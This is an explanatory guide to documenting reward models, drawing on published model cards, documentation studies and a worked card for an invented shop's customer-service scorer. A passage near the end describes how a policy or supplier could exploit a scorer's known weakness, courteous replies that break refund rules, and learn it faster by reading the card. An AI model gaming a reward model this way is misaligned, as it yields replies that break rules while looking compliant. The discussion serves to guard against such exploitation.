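In Skywork's worked example, a correct solution to an arithmetic problem scores 23.0 and an incorrect one about 3.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap implies odds of about 270 million to one in favour of the correct solution, which no realistic number of labels could confirm. If a team used this reward model with a β copied from a project with score gaps near 1, the KL penalty would have almost no effect. The gap in the same example grows by 0.14 with different serving software. At β = 0.1, a change of that size would alter the ideal policy's odds between two closely scored replies about fourfold, so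 the card should name the serving software and its numerical precision.

The Skywork card also covers its strongest model, the 40M variant, which the developers trained on 40 million pairs, "with about one third of the chosen-rejected pairs flipped", and recommend only for research. It nevertheless beats the standard 8B model on all seven benchmarks, averaging 88.6 against 85.8. Without a sentence of explanation on the card, a reader could easily mistake the flipped pairs for random label errors. According to a summary of the paper by Liu and colleagues, the team deliberately reversed pairs that two reward models had rejected and put them back into the training data. The extra 14 million pairs are about a third of 40 million, which is consistent with this account.

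The RewardBench 2 card is good evidence for recording training settings. Its six versions share a starting model and a data mixture but differ in learning rate and number of epochs, and their overall scores range from 53.4 to 64.9. The card lists every candidate, so readers can see that the recommended version is the best of six on the same benchmark. It unhelpfully describes the data as "Combined", but the header of a related card, the Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2*, names both datasets.

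The OLMo 2 card is less complete than it looks, because its results table covers chat models and omits the reward model. It calls the 7-billion-parameter reward model a variant of the 13-billion-parameter model, but elsewhere lists a 7-billion-parameter starting checkpoint. It also includes a warning about problematic outputs, although a reward model outputs only a number. Much of the text was probably copied from cards for chat models. The card for the Allen Institute for AI's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM* has a similar results table but adds the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and maximum length.

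People downloaded the CleanRL model 4,572 times in the month before the November 2024 copy. In the discussion *Documentation for model training & data?*, the user RylanSchaeffer asked twice which dataset and code the developers had used to train it. He also asked how they had trained it without a padding token, which fills out shorter texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. The padding token matters because a reward model that reads its score at the end of a reply needs a way to locate that end. A November 2025 copy of the discussion has no answer. Meanwhile, the maintainers of another library, TRL, had duplicated the files as *pythia-1b-deduped-tldr-rm*, so a second repository lacked the same information.

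Longer cards can have the same gaps. NVIDIA (2026) describes a generative reward model with 550 billion parameters, which the company used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra. The card, as reproduced by the hosting company Friendli, explains the model's two scores, which are helpfulness from 1 to 5 and a ranking from 1 to 6 with no value for a tie. It lists 226 datasets, mostly for the underlying language model, but describes the preference data in two sentences and gives no benchmark results. The card for an earlier reward model, NVIDIA's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), refers readers to a technical report marked "coming soon".

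### Studies of documentation

Larger samples give a better idea of which sections developers leave empty. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, examined 132 documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies. Thirty of the documents did not claim to be model cards. The researchers turned the original model-card proposal into 22 yes-or-no questions. For 18 questions, fewer than half the documents had the information. Only 32% described uses to avoid, 35% discussed bias or ethics, and fewer than 10% described how the developers had measured or dealt with ethical problems.

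Popular models on Hugging Face had no better documentation than less popular ones. The site calls every model's README file a "model card", but these files contained about as much information as the GitHub documents that never used the term. In 45 of the 132 cases, the document linked to a paper without summarising its main points. The study covers machine-learning models in general. It checked only whether information was present, so the percentages could overstate the quality of the documentation.

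Someone outside the team can add a missing card, but only with information that is already public. Hugging Face staff had written at least four of the cards in the study. In another case, *Add model card and metadata*, staff member nielsr offered to fill a gap with a paper link, a code link and a citation. These additions make a repository easier to find, but they don't explain why the team dropped a group of labellers.

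Bhat and colleagues therefore tried prompting data scientists during development. Their tool, DocML, shows the sections of a model card beside the notebook where a data scientist writes code. In a lab study with 16 participants, those who used the tool considered ethics and the model's context more deliberately and adopted better documentation habits. The result is encouraging, but a short study can't show whether people keep these habits under a deadline. For a reward model, the practical lesson is to record the rubric and tie rule when labelling starts, while the people who chose them still remember why.

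Language models can now draft model cards from papers. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,541 sets of linked papers, repositories and Hugging Face pages. The best model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, wrote cards that scored 4.50 out of 5 for faithfulness to the source but left out 21% of the fields in the reference cards. Giving it the repository and web page as well as the paper made almost no difference. Gemma-3-27B filled in nearly as many fields as Qwen3 but scored 3.94 for overall quality, compared with 4.55 for Qwen3.

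The ranking should be treated with some caution because the winning model had also selected the evidence for the reference cards, which other language models then wrote and edited. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to check. It makes sense to have software copy the loss, seed and commit from the configuration file, and to have the team write the entries that explain its decisions.

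The Evaluation Cards project addresses a different problem, how test results are reported. It collects published benchmark scores and shows what developers disclosed alongside what they did not. Only about 3% of the scores in its collection have complete documentation of the test setup. The project recommends publishing the version of the test software, the random seeds and the exact metric, which takes a developer little effort. It treats missing information as a claim that the developer chose not to make, although some developers simply forget to include it.

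### The completed card

Here is the card for the invented shop's reward model. The shop freezes every entry before optimisation except those marked "added later", which stay open until the run produces results.

| Field | Entry | Evidence | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.0, built from the reference policy's checkpoint | Hash of the weights | Which results apply to this model |
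| Intended use | Scoring customer-service replies in one training run, not sorting live replies | Team decision | Whether another project may reuse it |
| Rubric | Two versions; 70% of labels on late refunds follow the lenient version 1 | Rubric version stored with each label | Whether to relabel before the run |
| Labellers | 60% of labels from support staff, 40% from customers; labels per person unknown | Labelling records | Whether a few people dominate |
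| Labellers' role | Extend management's judgement on tone; supply evidence on refund rules and on what offends customers | Written before labelling | Whose labels to keep in a dispute |
| Coverage | 30,000 comparisons, 20% multi-turn; no multi-turn replies from the reference policy | Prompt types cross-tabulated with policies | Whether to include multi-turn prompts in the run |
| Input | 2,048 tokens, cut from the beginning; no order lookups | Scoring code | Which facts need a separate program to check them |
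| Ties | No tie option; tie rate unknown | Labelling form | How much to trust small score gaps |
| Loss | Plain Bradley–Terry, one epoch, seed 17, best of five checkpoints | Commit and configuration file | How to rebuild the model |
| Scores | Zero is the average of 16 reference replies; unit is the raw score gap | Scoring code | The value of β, here 0.1 |
| Calibration | Error of 0.075 before correction; temperature of 1.9 for reading scores as probabilities; refund disputes still overconfident | 2,000 pairs, single staff verdicts | Whether to read a score as a probability |
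| Accuracy | 80% on familiar cases, 69% on the policy's own replies, 58% on courteous replies that break refund rules | 1,000, 400 and 400 pairs | Whether to start the run |
| Labeller agreement by slice | Unknown | Not measured | Whether 69% is poor or close to the limit |
| Ensemble | Five members, for monitoring only; spread of 0.3 on familiar cases and 0.2 on rule-breaking replies | Same pairs as for accuracy | Where to collect labels |
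| Not tested | Free shipping, gift cards | List of slices | Whether the assistant may offer them |
| Stopping rule | Budget of 10 nats per answer; full entry attached | Approved before the run | When to pause |
| Added later: checks | Pending | Customers' comparisons and finance staff's reviews | Whether to continue |
| Added later: pauses and overrides | Pending | Signed reasons | Whether the rule constrained the team |
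| Added later: new faults | Pending | Examples from the run | What to relabel |
| Added later: final test | Pending | 500 unused prompts | Whether to release the assistant |

The shop should not start the run with this reward model. Most labels on late refunds follow the old, lenient rubric, and the model does badly on replies that break refund rules and is overconfident on refund disputes. The ensemble's low spread doesn't show that the scores are right, because every member learned from the same labels. No single entry proves that the old rubric caused the problem, but together they make it the most likely cause. Relabelling the late-refund comparisons would probably help more than adjusting β.

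The unknown entries are useful too, because they show what to measure next. For example, the shop can find the labellers' agreement rate on the policy's own replies by having a second person judge those 400 pairs. A card should use different words for a fact that nobody knows, a quantity that nobody measured and a fact that the company withholds, because a blank could mean any of these. NVIDIA's card for the Nemotron 3 Ultra scorer uses both "Unknown" and "Undisclosed" in its lists of data.

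### Frozen and appended fields

Freezing a field means nobody overwrites it once optimisation begins. If the shop later discovers that 75% of the late-refund labels followed version 1, it should add a dated correction and leave the original 70% in place. Readers can then see what the team knew when it started the run. Evaluation Cards has a similar policy of dated snapshots and versioned corrections.

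A card also has to identify the weights by something more reliable than a name, such as a hash. In January 2025 the Allen Institute for AI replaced its post-trained OLMo 2 models because the originals split text differently from the base models. The new models took the old names, and the originals were renamed with the ending "-preview". The institute announced the change at the top of the card, but a script that loaded the model by name would have switched to the new weights.

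A retrained reward model needs a new card rather than a note added to the old one. If the shop only adjusts β during a run, the reward model hasn't changed, so a dated log entry is enough.

### Objections

A company that regards its preference data as a trade secret can keep the whole card private, since the people who most need it, those running the optimisation or reusing the scorer, usually work for the company. In a public version, developers who can't disclose their data should still provide at least basic information about it, such as its distribution over groups, according to Bhat and colleagues' summary of the original model-card proposal. Even if the card is private, a court could order the company to hand over its list of known faults, and staff who expect that may write less candidly, which a template can't prevent.

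Labellers' privacy is easier to protect, at least for simple choices between two replies, because the card can give grouped figures. Written comments are riskier because a labeller might mention an employer or write in a recognisable style, and the comments behind NVIDIA's principle scorer, at 50 to 250 words, are long enough for either. A team that publishes such comments should screen them first and record the screening on the card.

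Completing the card takes substantial work, most of it in testing rather than writing. The shop's tests need 3,000 labelled pairs for the slices, 2,000 for calibration, 4,000 for checks during the run and 500 for the final test. That is 9,500 in total, nearly a third of the number of training comparisons. The shop could reuse some pairs, and it would need many of these tests to judge the assistant even without a card. For a short, low-stakes run, skipping most of the tests would be reasonable.

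Box-ticking is probably the most likely way for a card to fail. Bhat and colleagues quote a company that said only that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. The OLMo 2 card fills its sections with text about other models. The decisions column is a partial defence because the team can delete an entry if nobody can name a decision it might change. A careless team can still invent decisions, so someone from outside the project should read the card and try to use it.

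A list of weaknesses could also help someone exploit the scorer. If the shop used the scorer to choose between assistants from competing suppliers, a supplier who knew that courteous rule-breaking scored well could build an assistant that broke rules courteously. The policy could also learn this behaviour faster if the card ended up in its training text, or if it could read the repository during training. The shop should therefore publish the type of fault and the error rate, but keep the examples in a restricted file. Secrecy helps less once the weights are public, because anyone can then search for bad replies with high scores. These points come from reasoning about how scorers work, not from experiments.

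Programmatic verifiers are replacing some learned reward models. The final models in the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 families come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits maths and other tasks with definite answers. But NVIDIA still used learned reward models to train two large language models in 2026, Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Verifiers also need documentation, but it can be shorter and leave out labellers and calibration. For a program that checks refund promises, the shop would record the exact rule, the code version, and how often the program wrongly accepts or rejects a reply.

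### A minimum card

A small team can fit the most useful facts on one page:

1. The hash of the weights, the starting checkpoint and the code commit.
2. The source and number of comparisons, who made them, and the full rubric.
3. The models that wrote the answers.
4. The tie rule, the loss, and the zero point and unit of the scores.
5. Accuracy on 200 pairs of replies from the policy about to be trained, with its interval.
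6. Known faults, and topics that nobody tested.
7. The KL budget, the independent evaluator and the person who can stop the run.
8. The date, and a log of later changes.

The first two lines alone would have answered RylanSchaeffer's questions about data and code. The accuracy test takes the most work, but 200 pairs are enough to detect a scorer that is close to guessing, since the margin of error at 70% accuracy is about ±6 points.

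This version leaves out ensembles, temperature scaling and most slices. A team with a little more time should first add one adversarial slice for the mistake that would harm it most, such as a forbidden refund. If another team asks to reuse the reward model, the original developers should add the labellers' backgrounds and a calibration test on the new team's prompts before handing over the model.
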